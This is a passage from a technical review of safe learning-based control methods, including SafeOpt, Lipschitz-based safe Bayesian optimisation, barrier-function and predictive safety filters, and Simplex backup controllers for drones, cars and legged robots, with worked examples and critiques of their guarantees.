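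SafeOpt, again with β = 2, made its first three trials close to the initial gains, then spread out over the safe region and finally concentrated on the best part of it. No setting fell below the threshold in 30 trials, and the final controller was much faster and smoother than the first. Even if the trials had been independent, 30 trials without a violation would rule out only violation rates above about 10% per trial, at 95% confidence.

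Safety here also means something narrower than staying inside an invariant set. The threshold applies to a score for the whole trial, and the group reasons that unstable controllers will usually score badly. The score is available only after the trial ends, so SafeOpt cannot intervene to save a drone during a bad trial. According to the 2017 paper, such methods also produce a policy for one task and need the system to be reset.

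### A bound that users cannot check

Both methods get their formal guarantee from an upper bound on the complexity of an unknown function. The technical measure is the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that a kernel generates. Each function in the family is a sum of kernel-shaped bumps (or a limit of such sums), and if the bumps have centres aᵢ and weights αᵢ, the norm is

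‖f‖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ)).

Tall or steep functions have large norms. With the Matérn kernel from the earlier example, any function that drops from 1 to −1 over one length-scale has a norm of at least 2, and one that drops that far over a tenth of a length-scale has a norm of at least 12.

The norm depends on the whole function, including the parts that nobody has measured. A narrow dip between two measurements raises the norm but does not appear in the data. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found no known mathematical description of the norm that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into the upper bound a safety proof needs. Several descriptions use finite sets of function values, but numerical methods built on them yield only lower bounds. They also found that every implementation of SafeOpt that they knew of had replaced the theoretical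 β with a convenient constant, such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee.

To test whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 artificial functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10, and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with 20 trials per run. The results below are for four ways of setting the band.

| Setting | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring |
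|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Assumed norm 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Assumed norm 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Assumed norm 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |

The column for the worst function matters most, because an engineer has one plant and does not know which kind of function it will produce. The table also shows that assuming a very large norm does not solve the problem. At twice the true norm, SafeOpt was safe mostly because it did nothing in two out of three runs. A wrong kernel can also cause violations, and some runs became unsafe when the group gave SafeOpt the correct norm but a length-scale four times too long.

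These functions were artificial, and the group set the thresholds so that a good part of each function's range was unsafe, so the violation rates do not carry over to a drone. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) does give some evidence from hardware. It mentions an earlier project that used safe optimisation to tune a single parameter on a race car and reported some safety violations.

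### Replacing the bound or estimating it

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), needs two numbers from the user: L, the steepest slope the performance function can have, and E, the largest possible measurement error. After a trial at setting a with measured score y, another setting b is safe if

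y − E − L × (distance from a to b) ≥ threshold.

If a setting scores 0.8 and the threshold is 0.2, with E = 0.1 and L = 5, then every setting within 0.1 of that one is safe. The guarantee is certain, with no failure probability δ, as long as L and E are correct. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a bad β can waste trials but cannot cause a violation. On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations and failed to start in only 0.018% of runs. It also found slightly better settings than SafeOpt, although the group has no proof that it always explores well.

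In these tests the group calculated L from the true function and added 10%. An engineer with a real plant cannot do that, and the slope is often steepest at settings that have not been tried. For example, suppose the one-dimensional plant starts at x = 0.01 with the policy u = −kx. After five seconds (250 steps), the tilt is practically zero at both k = 0.30 and k = 0.29, so the measured slope is too. At k = 0.20 the tilt is still 0.01, but at 0.19 it reaches 0.12, and at 0.18 the plant has passed its limit. An estimate of L from the safe settings around 0.30 would miss this sharp rise. Fiedler and colleagues also reject such estimates because the trials needed to make them would already have to be safe.

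An engineer can argue about the value of L, because it limits how much the performance can change when a gain changes by a given amount. Menn and colleagues used this approach to tune the steering controller of a self-driving test car, with separate limits for several safety constraints. Each trial was one lap of a test track. The car's tracking improved, and it did not leave the track or break any of the other constraints. They suggest getting L from a sensitivity analysis or from simulation data. If L comes from a simulator, the guarantee depends on how accurately the simulator models the region where performance changes fastest, so the sim-to-real gap is a problem again.

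Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L and E are usually unknown too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. They keep the norm and estimate it from data, extending the approach of *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024). In each round, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far and takes one of their largest norms as the bound. As data accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the bound tightens. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only two.

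The proof assumes that the norm of the true function behaves like another draw from the same source as the norms of the random functions. The group concedes that nobody has access to such a source and that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about the plant. The 200 test functions were random sums of kernel bumps, like the functions that produced the estimate, so the test gives little evidence about plants whose true function has a different form.

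The group also ran the algorithm on a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that balances on the end of a rotating arm. The algorithm tuned two gains in 30 trials without a violation. With the reported settings, the theorem guarantees a safe run with a probability of about 89%.

Two papers continue this work. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues drop both the norm and the slope. The user describes how to generate random functions that could plausibly be the true one, and the error band is the envelope of many such functions that fit the data. This can handle sudden jumps, which a limit on slope excludes. On a Furuta pendulum, the method tuned the controller in 20 trials without a violation. But the band is valid only if the true function could have come from the user's generator, and the group states that its guarantee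 depends on this choice. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) returns to estimating the norm from samples and, in an example with 50 data points, compares the resulting error bound with the actual error on a fine grid.

All of these methods still require the user to assume something that the data cannot confirm. A slope limit is probably the easiest assumption to defend on a plant that engineers understand well, because they can check it against physics and will know what it means if the limit turns out to be wrong. On a plant they understand poorly, none of the alternatives has a clear advantage.

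### Why the examples are small

SafeOpt checks a grid of combinations of settings, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of settings. The quadrotor experiment used 100 values for each of two gains. At the same resolution, three gains would need a million combinations and six a trillion. Fiedler and colleagues put the practical limit for algorithms of this type at about three dimensions.

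The 2017 method has the same problem with the plant's states, because its grid covers those and not the policy's weights. Its neural network could therefore have more than a thousand adjustable weights without difficulty. A pendulum has two state variables, an angle and a speed, so 100 values of each make 10,000 grid states. The full motion of a drone has twelve, which would make 10²⁴. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest a grid that is finely spaced only where necessary. The certification does not have to run in real time, because the plant can keep using the last certified policy while the computer works.

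Newer algorithms avoid a single large grid. In a variant of LoSBO, the safe settings form overlapping balls around past trials, and the algorithm searches each ball separately. Tokmak and colleagues (2025) use small cubes around past trials, each with its own grid and its own estimate of the norm. In simulation, they tuned up to eight numbers, each a constant correction added to one motor command of an already trained policy. SafeOpt made no noticeable progress in the two largest of these tests.

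Local search reduces the computation needed but not the number of trials. If each trial proves a ball of radius 0.1 safe, covering a square with sides of length 1 takes at least 32 trials. Covering an eight-dimensional cube with sides of the same length takes at least 24 million. In high dimensions, a safe optimiser can therefore improve on its starting point, but it would need too many trials to search the whole range for a better region.

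Optimisation without a safety rule does not face this barrier. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,000 dimensions using little more than linear regression. A rough model that points in the right direction is enough for their optimiser, which may try a bad setting and learn from it, but not for a safe optimiser, which must prove that a setting is safe before trying it.

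The Gaussian process also needs more memory and computation as measurements accumulate. The formulas for μ and σ use a matrix with one row and one column for every measurement. At 50 measurements a second, an hour produces 180,000, and the matrix would take up about 260 gigabytes at standard precision. The experiments on the drone and the pendulums avoided this because they needed only 20 to 50 measurements each. A learner that runs for months would have to discard or compress most of its data, and its error band would have to remain valid afterwards.

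## Pendulums, cars and model racers: correcting each action before it reaches the plant

A safety filter checks every action the learner proposes and changes it as little as safety requires. With the algorithms in the previous section, each new policy or setting must be proven safe before the plant can run with it. With a filter, the proof covers the filter instead, so the policy can change at any time, or never improve, without making the plant unsafe. But the filter has to run many times a second, and it needs a correct description of the states from which the plant can still recover.

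### The barrier condition

A control barrier function h is zero or positive inside a chosen set of states and negative outside it. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, require that in every state of the set some available action satisfies

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(present state),

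where η is a number between 0 and 1. A controller that always picks such an action keeps h from becoming negative, so the set is invariant. A Lyapunov function has to fall at every step, which drives the plant to its target, but a barrier function lets the plant move freely inside the set. The value of η limits how fast the plant may approach the edge. With η = 1, the next state only has to lie in the set. With η = 0.5, h may shrink by at most half per step.

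For the one-dimensional plant, next x = 1.2x + u, the function h = 0.75 − |x| works for every η, because a push of 0.2|x| against the tilt leaves x and h unchanged. Inside the set, this push is at most 0.15. Suppose x = 0.6, so h = 0.15, and the learner proposes u = +0.1. The next x would be 0.82, from which the motor cannot bring the plant back. With η = 1, the next x can be at most 0.75, so u can be at most 0.03. With η = 0.5, the next h must be at least 0.075, so the next x can be at most 0.675 and u at most −0.045. The filter returns the permitted action nearest to the proposal, which is 0.03 in the first case and −0.045 in the second. A proposal of −0.1 would pass unchanged in both cases.

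The stricter condition helps when the model is slightly wrong. A command of 0.03 puts the plant exactly on the edge, where it needs the motor's full strength at every later step and any error means losing control of it. A command of −0.045 puts it at 0.675, where the condition leaves about a third of the motor's strength in reserve.

With one motor, finding the nearest permitted action means cutting the command off at a limit. With several motors, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

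minimise ‖u − u_RL‖² subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(present state) and the motors' limits,

where u_RL is the learner's proposal. If the next state depends linearly on the command and h is linear in the state, this is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that a computer can solve quickly enough for real-time control. The function 0.75 − |x| is not linear, but the filter can impose 0.75 − x and 0.75 + x as two separate barriers.

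### RL-CBF: learning from the corrected action

The simplest design adds the filter's correction to whatever the learner proposes. Cheng and colleagues point out that the learner then updates its policy around its own proposal, and not around the action that the plant carried out. If a policy proposes to hit an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the next update still starts from the collision. Their algorithm, RL-CBF, therefore builds each action from three parts:

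u = u_RL + u_bar + u_CBF.

The first part comes from the policy network, the second is the sum of the corrections from earlier rounds of learning, and the third is the correction still needed. On the one-dimensional plant with η = 0.5, the filter corrects the proposal of +0.1 at x = 0.6 by −0.145 in the first round. In the second round, u_bar adds that −0.145 from the start, so the learner explores around −0.045, which the filter permits.

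A second neural network learns to approximate the sum of all earlier corrections, because recomputing them exactly would require storing every earlier policy. The network's errors cannot make an action unsafe, because the filter computes u_CBF last. However, the approximation loses a performance guarantee that the exact version has when the learner uses TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy).

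The engineers' model may be poor, so RL-CBF adds an unknown function of the state, d(s), and learns it with a Gaussian process. The filter assumes the worst value of d(s) within the error band. If the band on the one-dimensional plant is ±0.02, the largest permitted command at x = 0.6 falls from −0.045 to −0.065. As data narrow the band, the filter intervenes less. Cheng and colleagues fit the Gaussian process only to the latest 1,000 or so measurements, which keeps the computation small but leaves a wide band in states the plant has not visited recently.

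They tested RL-CBF on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright, using two standard algorithms, TRPO and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). With the filter, both stayed within the limit throughout training and soon came close to the best possible score. Without it, both exceeded the limit badly while learning. Under the first filtered policy, the pendulum leaned at the edge of the permitted region, held up only by the filter, but by the last policy the filter's correction had fallen to zero.

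The second test simulated five cars in a line, with the learner driving the fourth. The learner had to save fuel, while the filter had to keep a gap of at least 2 metres using a model that left out drag and represented the neighbouring drivers inaccurately. No filtered run broke this limit, while almost all the unfiltered runs had collisions, even late in training. DDPG never found a good policy in this test, with or without the filter, but the filtered version remained safe.

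The theorem does not fully explain these results. It puts all the unknown dynamics into d(s), which does not depend on the action. But the pendulum model overstated both mass and length by 40%, so the real motor turned the pendulum about 2.7 times as strongly as the model predicted, and the size of that error depends on the action. Also, the suggested band of two standard deviations is valid only for each state separately, as in Berkenkamp and colleagues' pendulum experiment. The simulations show that the filter tolerated these gaps on two small problems.

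### Predictive safety filters

RL-CBF requires a valid barrier function in advance, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that finding one is difficult and takes a lot of computation. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) replace the barrier function with a predictive safety filter, which at each step accepts an action only if it can compute a safe continuation.

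1. From the present state, the filter searches for a sequence of N commands whose first command is as close as possible to the learner's proposal.
2. According to the model, every state along the way must respect the limits, and the last must lie in a terminal set, a small region that an existing controller is known to keep safe.
3. If the filter finds such a plan, it applies the first command and discards the rest once it has a new plan at the next step.
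4. If it finds no new plan, it follows the remainder of the last one. When that runs out, the plant is in the terminal set and the existing controller takes over.

Suppose the engineers have certified the one-dimensional plant only up to |x| = 0.5 and use that region as the terminal set. The filter can keep the plant safe up to |x| = 0.71 with ten-step plans and up to 0.743 with twenty-step plans, compared with a true limit of 0.75. At x = 0.6, it would change the proposal of +0.1 to −0.018 with ten steps and to 0.022 with twenty, close to the 0.03 that the exact invariant set allows. Longer plans therefore compensate for a small certified region but need more computation per step.

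Because the model is imperfect, the plant will drift from the plan, so the filter tightens the limits for later steps. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's experiment, which uses a twenty-step plan, the limits shrink by 2% for the first step and by about 38% at the end. The plan must also avoid states and actions for which the model is too uncertain. Their theorem guarantees safety at all times with a chosen probability, provided that a plan exists at the start, the model errors stay small enough with that probability, and the plant can correct small deviations from a plan.

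In a simulated test of the filter, a pendulum had to swing from hanging to upright without passing the vertical by more than 5 degrees. The initial data covered only the region around the hanging position. The learner succeeded after eight episodes, or 30 seconds, without breaking the limits, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. The same learning policy broke the limits when it ran without the filter.

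### A racing car on a model track

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, applied this kind of filter to a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car on a track 80 cm wide. Cameras measured the car's position. Eighty times a second, a laptop computed a 60-step plan covering three-quarters of a second. The model included the tyres' sideways grip, because a racing car operates near the point where it slides. Each plan had to end close to the centre line, in an ellipsoid of states from which a simple controller can follow the track.

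In the first experiment, a person drove with a joystick. While the driver steered sensibly, the car followed the joystick closely. When the driver deliberately missed corners or swerved towards the wall, the filter changed both steering and throttle and kept the car on the track.

In the second experiment, a neural network learned to race by imitation. The network drove the car behind the filter, an expert controller then computed the action it would have taken in each state the car had visited, and the network retrained on those actions. In the first episode the network steered to cut corners and the filter often had to intervene. A few episodes later there were almost no major interventions, and the car's path was closer to the expert's. The policy did change between runs on a physical machine, but it learned by copying an expert instead of maximising a reward, so it did not explore risky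 actions deliberately. The filter therefore had an easier task than it would in reinforcement learning.

The guarantee is also weaker than the driving suggests. Tearle and colleagues showed that the terminal set is invariant only on stretches of constant curvature, and they relied on experience for the joins between stretches. To ensure that the computer always found a plan, they heavily penalized violations of the track limits instead of forbidding them, so the filter may return a plan that leaves the track if it finds nothing better. *Chronos and CRS* (2022), which describes a miniature-car platform and its software, includes a filter of the same form.

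### Filtering with recorded data instead of a model

A filter can also work without equations for the plant. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022) start from recorded commands and measurements. They assume that the plant is linear and that the noise has a known bound, and compute a set containing every linear model that could have produced the recordings. They use this set to calculate, for each future step, a region that must contain the plant's state. If the region for a proposed action touches an obstacle, the filter looks for the action closest to it that has a plan whose regions all avoid obstacles. If it finds none, the robot brakes.

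The one-dimensional plant from the previous section is the simplest example. The test there left the growth factor between 1.18 and 1.22 and the certified region ending at about 0.68, so at x = 0.6 the filter must limit the action to at most −0.05. With the exact model, the limit would be 0.03. The difference comes from uncertainty about which model is true.

In simulation, a wheeled robot collided in 17% of runs without this filter and a quadrotor in 22%. Neither collided with it. The filter also helped the robots reach their goals more often, raising the wheeled robot's success rate from 38% to 55% and the quadrotor's from 46% to 68%. But the guarantee applies only to linear plants, and Selim and colleagues leave to later work both nonlinear plants and the question of how much data is enough. A real quadrotor tilts to move, so a linear model fits it well only in gentle flight.

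### When no action is permitted

A gust, a shove or a model error can put the plant in a state where no action satisfies the filter's condition. The optimisation problem then has no solution, but the plant still needs a command.

RL-CBF relaxes the condition by an amount ε, which it penalises so heavily that ε stays at zero whenever possible. Cheng and colleagues prove that the plant then remains in a larger set, h ≥ −ε/η, as long as no state in that set needs a bigger relaxation. No such set exists for the one-dimensional plant, because the motor cannot hold the tilt beyond 0.75 and the required relaxation grows at every step. Relaxing the condition helps only where the plant can still recover, for example after a small push past a conservative barrier.

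In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second planning problem, which always has a solution, to steer the plant back towards the states in which the original predictive filter works. They prove that the plant approaches those states over time and demonstrate the method in numerical examples.

Some states allow no return at all, and the best a controller can then do is limit the damage. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a neural network Q(s, a) to predict the worst harm that will follow if the plant takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as it can. A second network serves as the filter. It learns to minimise

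‖a − a_RL‖² + λ × max(Q(s, a) + δ, 0),

where a_RL is the proposal, δ a safety margin and λ a large weight. When safe actions exist, the second term vanishes for them and the filter picks one close to the proposal. When none exists, the second term dominates and the filter picks an action with nearly the least predicted harm. An ideal minimiser comes within D²/λ of the least, where D is the greatest distance between two possible actions. The filter needs no separate emergency mode, and in two test environments it ran 18 times faster than a search over about a thousand candidate actions.

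Zhang and colleagues applied this to a humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep its whole body out of an area reserved for people. They did not count a fall as unsafe. In simulated walking, 99.95% of runs were safe with FAITH, compared with 80.37% without a filter, and the robot kept 97% of its unfiltered reward. With a simpler barrier filter, 99.71% of runs were safe and the reward was almost the same. When a shove started each run, 85.45% of runs were safe with FAITH and 84.52% with the best barrier filter. In the runs where every method failed, the robot intruded about 7% less deeply with FAITH than with the best alternative, but this difference was much smaller than the variation between runs.

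The group then ran the finished controller, which had learned entirely in simulation, on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. After a light push, the robot regained its balance without touching the boxes representing a person, and after a hard push it fell away from them. Zhang and colleagues present these runs as demonstrations and give no failure rates.

### A barrier in the wrong place

A filter with a wrong barrier function can approve actions after which the plant can no longer be kept safe. The most tempting mistake is to use the safety limit itself as the barrier, which on the one-dimensional plant gives h = 1 − |x|. Suppose η = 0.5, x = 0.7, and the learner keeps proposing the full push outwards. The filter lets the plant move to 0.85, then 0.925, then 0.9625, and each of these steps satisfies the condition. At the fourth step, even the full push back takes x to 1.005, which is past the limit.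 No actions could have kept the plant within the limit after the first step, yet the next two steps still satisfied the filter's condition.

Zhang and colleagues tested a barrier with a similar flaw. It was designed as if the controller could set the simulated object's speed at will, although the object's acceleration was limited. A reward outside the safety limits drew the object towards the edge. When the barrier was set to slow the approach early, 99.95% of runs were safe, but they earned less reward. No runs were safe when the setting allowed a faster approach, because the object could not brake in time.

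The remedy is a barrier that accounts for speed and motor limits. Calculating it exactly requires considering every combination of state variables, and Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, put the practical limit at six variables. For larger plants, researchers train a neural network to approximate the result, which introduces errors. Oh and colleagues compared two filters built from such a network in simulated driving tasks. The first relied on the network's estimate of whether each state was safe, and it allowed some violations. The second used the network only to choose backup actions. It simulated the results of those actions and accepted a proposed action only if the car could still stop afterward. This filter had no violations in any of the five training runs per task, but its forecasts could be exact because the car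 was itself a simulation.

A learned filter has also run on a real drive-by-wire car with a motor in each wheel. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports safe shared control of this car in a racing task on a closed course. The method concentrates training data at the boundary of the safe set, where errors matter most. Nobody can compute the car's exact safe set, so the filter's benchmark was a larger neural network trained on more data. Agreement between the two networks does not rule out a shared error.

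### How filtering changes what the learner learns

A filter can hide the consequences of bad actions. On the one-dimensional plant at x = 0.6 with η = 1, every proposal between 0.03 and 0.15 produces the same command, next state and reward. The learner cannot learn from this data that 0.15 is worse than 0.03, so it may keep proposing 0.15, and the plant then fails if engineers remove the filter.

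*CBF-RL* (2025) measured this effect in a simulated task of driving between round obstacles. A policy trained behind a filter did well with the filter on but markedly worse without it. In the paper's example, a policy trained with both the filter and a reward term for safety still reached its goal after the filter was removed. Selim and colleagues likewise penalise the learner for each proposed action that the filter has to replace. However, a penalty brings safety back into the reward, so designers have to balance its size against the task.

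The other remedy is to leave the filter on permanently. Oh and colleagues prove that this need not reduce long-run performance. Their filter is perfect, meaning that it blocks an action only if the action would take the plant out of its largest invariant set. Only filtered actions reach the plant, so it stays safe under any learning algorithm, even one that proposes unsafe actions. An algorithm that would converge on an ordinary problem still converges with the filter on, and the best policy it can find performs as well as the best safe policy.

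Real filters are more restrictive than that. On the one-dimensional plant, the theorem covers the condition with η = 1 but not the one with η = 0.5. At x = 0.6, the η = 0.5 condition also blocks the harmless commands between −0.045 and 0.03. The proof also assumes that the plant never changes, so a filter that starts out perfect can become wrong as the plant wears. Even so, in Oh and colleagues' driving tests, the filtered learners matched or beat the final scores of two unfiltered methods.

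Adding a filter only after training works poorly. Zhang and colleagues trained one policy through the filter and another without exposure to the filter's effects. In a simulated driving task, the first scored 19.20 and the second 8.96. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps one filter in place during both training and operation, so that the policy learns tactics that rarely trigger it.

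Blocking actions also changes what the learner can explore, which can speed up learning. In one of Oh and colleagues' tasks, the car earned more reward by driving fast near a wall, and the better filter shortened training considerably by preventing attempts that would have crashed into it. In another task, where safe routes were common, the gain was small.

But some of the blocked actions would have been informative. As the previous section showed, the most useful measurements on the one-dimensional plant come from near the edge of its invariant set, where a cautious filter intervenes most. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter partly solves this problem by letting the plant enter new regions as the model's uncertainty about them shrinks.

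The problem is harder for a learned filter, because it needs data on unsafe states to recognise them. FAITH keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe states, and during training it sometimes hands control to a backup policy to collect more varied data. Without those backup runs, the share of safe runs in the test with limited acceleration fell from 100% to an average of 84%, with large differences between repetitions. On a real plant, recording an unsafe state means having an accident, so engineers have to train this kind of filter mostly in simulation, and the sim-to-real gap then affects the filter as well as the policy.

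## A quadruped robot with a backup controller that also teaches

A safety filter has to judge every action quickly and accurately. Many plants already have a simpler fallback, a modest controller that engineers understand well enough to analyse. The Simplex architecture keeps such a controller in reserve. Lui Sha, the computer scientist most closely associated with the architecture, described it in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity. According to *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026), Simplex was originally designed for testing new, complicated controllers on safety-critical plants, and engineers later used it to update control software while a plant was running.

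Simplex has three parts: an unverified controller that normally runs the plant, a verified backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them based on the plant's state. In its basic form, the monitor does not check individual actions, so it needs no optimisation while the plant runs. It must, however, switch to the backup early enough for the backup to keep the plant safe.

On the one-dimensional plant, next x = 1.2x + u, a backup that pushes back with the motor's full strength of 0.15 can recover from any |x| below 0.75. If the monitor hands control to the backup once |x| exceeds 0.45, the learner can push |x| to at most 0.69 before the backup takes over. From there, the backup needs nine steps to bring |x| back below 0.45. With a threshold of 0.7, the learner could push |x| to 0.99, where the backup can no longer recover.

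Cao and colleagues built the SeC-Learning Machine (short for "Simplex-enabled safe continual learning") on this architecture. They claim it provides lifetime safety. The learner, called the student, trains on the plant itself. The backup, called the teacher, takes over near the limits and supplies corrected actions for the student to train on.

### The learner's two-part action

The learner follows Phy-DRL (physics-regulated deep reinforcement learning), which Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each command is a sum:

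a = a_learned + Fs.

The first part comes from a neural network. The second is a fixed formula that engineers derive from a linear model of the plant, next s = As + Ba. The designer caps the size of the learned part. A low cap keeps the behaviour close to the formula's, which engineers can analyse, while a high cap gives the network more room to improve on the formula.

Let V(s) stand for sᵀPs. The safety envelope is the ellipsoid V(s) ≤ 1 from the first section, and V is 0 at the target state. One part of the reward measures safety by comparing two values of V:

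r = V((A + BF)s) − V(actual next state).

The first term is the value that the model predicts for the formula alone, without the network. The designer chooses F and P so that this prediction is less than αV(s), where α is a number below 1. The plant then stays in the envelope as long as r is at least α − 1 at every step, because

V(next state) = V((A + BF)s) − r ≤ αV(s) + 1 − α,

and the right-hand side cannot exceed 1 while V(s) is at most 1.

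This proof is valid, but it depends on the learner's success. We can compute r only after the plant has moved, and a half-trained network may well produce an r that is too low. Phy-DRL alone therefore guarantees safety only for a policy that already earns enough reward, and the SeC-Learning Machine adds the backup to keep the plant safe until then.

### Taking over and correcting the memory

The monitor switches control to the backup when V(s) reaches a threshold ε below 1. The backup keeps control for a fixed number of steps, the dwell time τ, so that it can move the plant well inside the envelope before the learner takes over again. This leaves room for the learner's next mistake. For the robot, Cao and colleagues set τ to 10 steps and ε to 0.65 (their appendix gives 0.6).

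The learner trains on a memory of past steps, each recording a state, an action and the result. During the dwell time, the network's own proposals never reach the plant. Storing them beside results that the backup produced would mislead the network, so the memory receives the learned action that would have given the backup's command:

stored a_learned = backup's command − Fs.

Suppose that x = 0.4 on the one-dimensional plant, so the fixed formula −0.3x gives −0.12. The network proposes adding +0.10, but the backup takes over and applies −0.15, which moves the plant to 0.33. The memory stores −0.15 + 0.12 = −0.03 as the learned action. This record is accurate because a network output of −0.03 would have produced the same command and the same result. RL-CBF addressed the same problem by training a second network to predict the filter's corrections. This method instead uses the backup's actions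 as ordinary training examples, about ten for each takeover.

### A backup computed for the present state

The learner's formula uses one linear model for the whole envelope. The backup instead uses the plant's nonlinear equations to calculate new matrices A and B for the current state, then designs a controller only for the neighbourhood of that state.

When the backup takes over at state s₀, it steers towards a target c = χs₀, where the designer chooses χ between −1 and 1. With χ = 0 the target is the centre of the envelope, and with χ = 0.5 it is halfway between s₀ and the centre. The backup's command is F̂e, where e = s − c is the offset from the target. The backup computes the gains F̂ along with a matrix P̂, which defines an error measure E(e) = eᵀP̂e. The states whose error is no larger than it was at takeover form a second ellipsoid around the target, called the patch.

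A solver finds F̂ and P̂ in about 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. The simulated cart-pole in the group's tests receives a new action every 0.033 seconds, so a solution can be more than one step old when it arrives. The solver therefore runs continuously alongside the learner so that a recent solution is always ready.

The main theorem needs a bound on model mismatch. Let h(e) be the part of the plant's motion that the backup's model misses. The theorem assumes that for any two errors e₁ and e₂ in the patch,

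V(h(e₁) − h(e₂)) ≤ κV(e₁ − e₂).

The constant κ limits how quickly the mismatch changes from one state to another. Cao and colleagues set it to 0.02. On the one-dimensional plant, that value would allow the growth factor of 1.2 to be wrong by up to √0.02, or about 0.14.

The solver then has to satisfy two conditions. The first keeps the new ellipsoid close in shape to the old one:

sᵀPs < sᵀP̂s < ηsᵀPs for every nonzero s, where η is slightly above 1.

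The second requires the modelled error to shrink fast enough to leave a reserve for the mismatch:

(1 + ω) × E(Ae + BF̂e) < (β − κη(1 + 1/ω)) × E(e) for every nonzero e,

where the designer picks β between 0 and 1 and ω above 0. Both are linear matrix inequalities in disguise, a type of problem for which standard solvers exist. If a solution exists and the bound κ is correct, the theorem draws two conclusions:

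1. The error measure falls to at most β times its previous value at every step under the backup.
2. The patch lies inside the safety envelope, provided that (1 − χ)²ηε + χ²ε ≤ 0.5.

With ε = 0.65 and η = 1.2, aiming at the envelope's centre (χ = 0) gives 1.2 × 0.65 = 0.78, which fails the test. Aiming halfway (χ = 0.5) gives 0.25 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.65 ≈ 0.36, which passes. The group's robot settings, χ = 0.25 and η = 1.1, give 0.44.

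A patch can fail this test and still lie inside the envelope. The limit is 0.5 because the proof uses a crude inequality that doubles both terms. The test excludes the target χ = 0, even though the first condition alone shows that V stays below ηε = 0.78 everywhere in its patch, which is comfortably inside the envelope.

The first conclusion also yields a dwell time. To reduce the error measure from E₀ to δ, the backup needs at most

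ln(δ/E₀) / ln β

steps, rounded up. With β = 0.8, a reduction from 0.4 to 0.04 takes 11 steps. A β close to 1 makes the second condition easier to satisfy but weakens the promise. The appendix lists 0.95 for the cart-pole and 0.99 for the robot, though under the symbol α. If these are the values of β, the ten-step dwell time guarantees a reduction of about 40% on the cart-pole and only 10% on the robot. The real reduction may be larger, but the theorem does not establish it.

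### From a simulated pole to five minutes on a robot

The first test used a cart-pole, a pole hinged to a cart that moves to keep it upright. The cart had to stay within 0.9 metres of the centre and the pole within 0.8 radians (46 degrees) of vertical. Cao and colleagues trained the learner in one simulator with random pushes and random friction, then moved it to a second simulator that stood in for the real plant and had friction outside the training range. The backup controller's model was also imperfect because its equations left out friction.

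They compared three controllers: the pre-trained policy without further learning, the same policy learning without a backup, and the full SeC-Learning Machine. They deliberately examined the two learners early, after two, three, four and five episodes of at most 50 seconds, when neither could have learned much. From the plotted starting states, the plant stayed inside the envelope with the SeC-Learning Machine at all four stages and left it with the other two controllers. Across five random seeds, the policy also learned faster and more steadily with the backup.

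The second test used a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. Its model has ten state variables: the height of the body, three angles, three speeds and three rotation rates. The learner had trained in simulation to walk at 0.6 metres per second, and the real robot had to walk at 0.35. The safety limits allowed the body's height to vary by 12 centimetres and its heading by 0.2 radians (11 degrees). They also capped its turning rate and allowed forward speeds from zero to 0.7 metres per second, twice the commanded speed.

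The learner trained on the robot for 20 episodes of 15 seconds, or five minutes. The comparison favoured the baseline, a learner without a backup, because the group judged it after all 20 episodes but judged the SeC-Learning Machine in its first. They report that the pre-trained policy did not keep the robot safe and that learning without the backup gave no assurance of safety either. With the backup, the plotted height and speed stayed within the limits in the 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th episodes. The group also switched the backup off in a 20th episode, and a video shows the robot walking safely under the learner's control alone.

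This is stronger evidence than a hardware test of a finished policy, because the policy was changing while the robot ran, but it is still a short test on one machine. The group gives no count of violations. Even 20 independent episodes without a violation would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of nearly 14% per episode. The first episode mainly tests the monitor and backup, while the last shows that the corrected memory can produce a safe policy, at least on the ground where the robot learned.

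### A jump past the threshold

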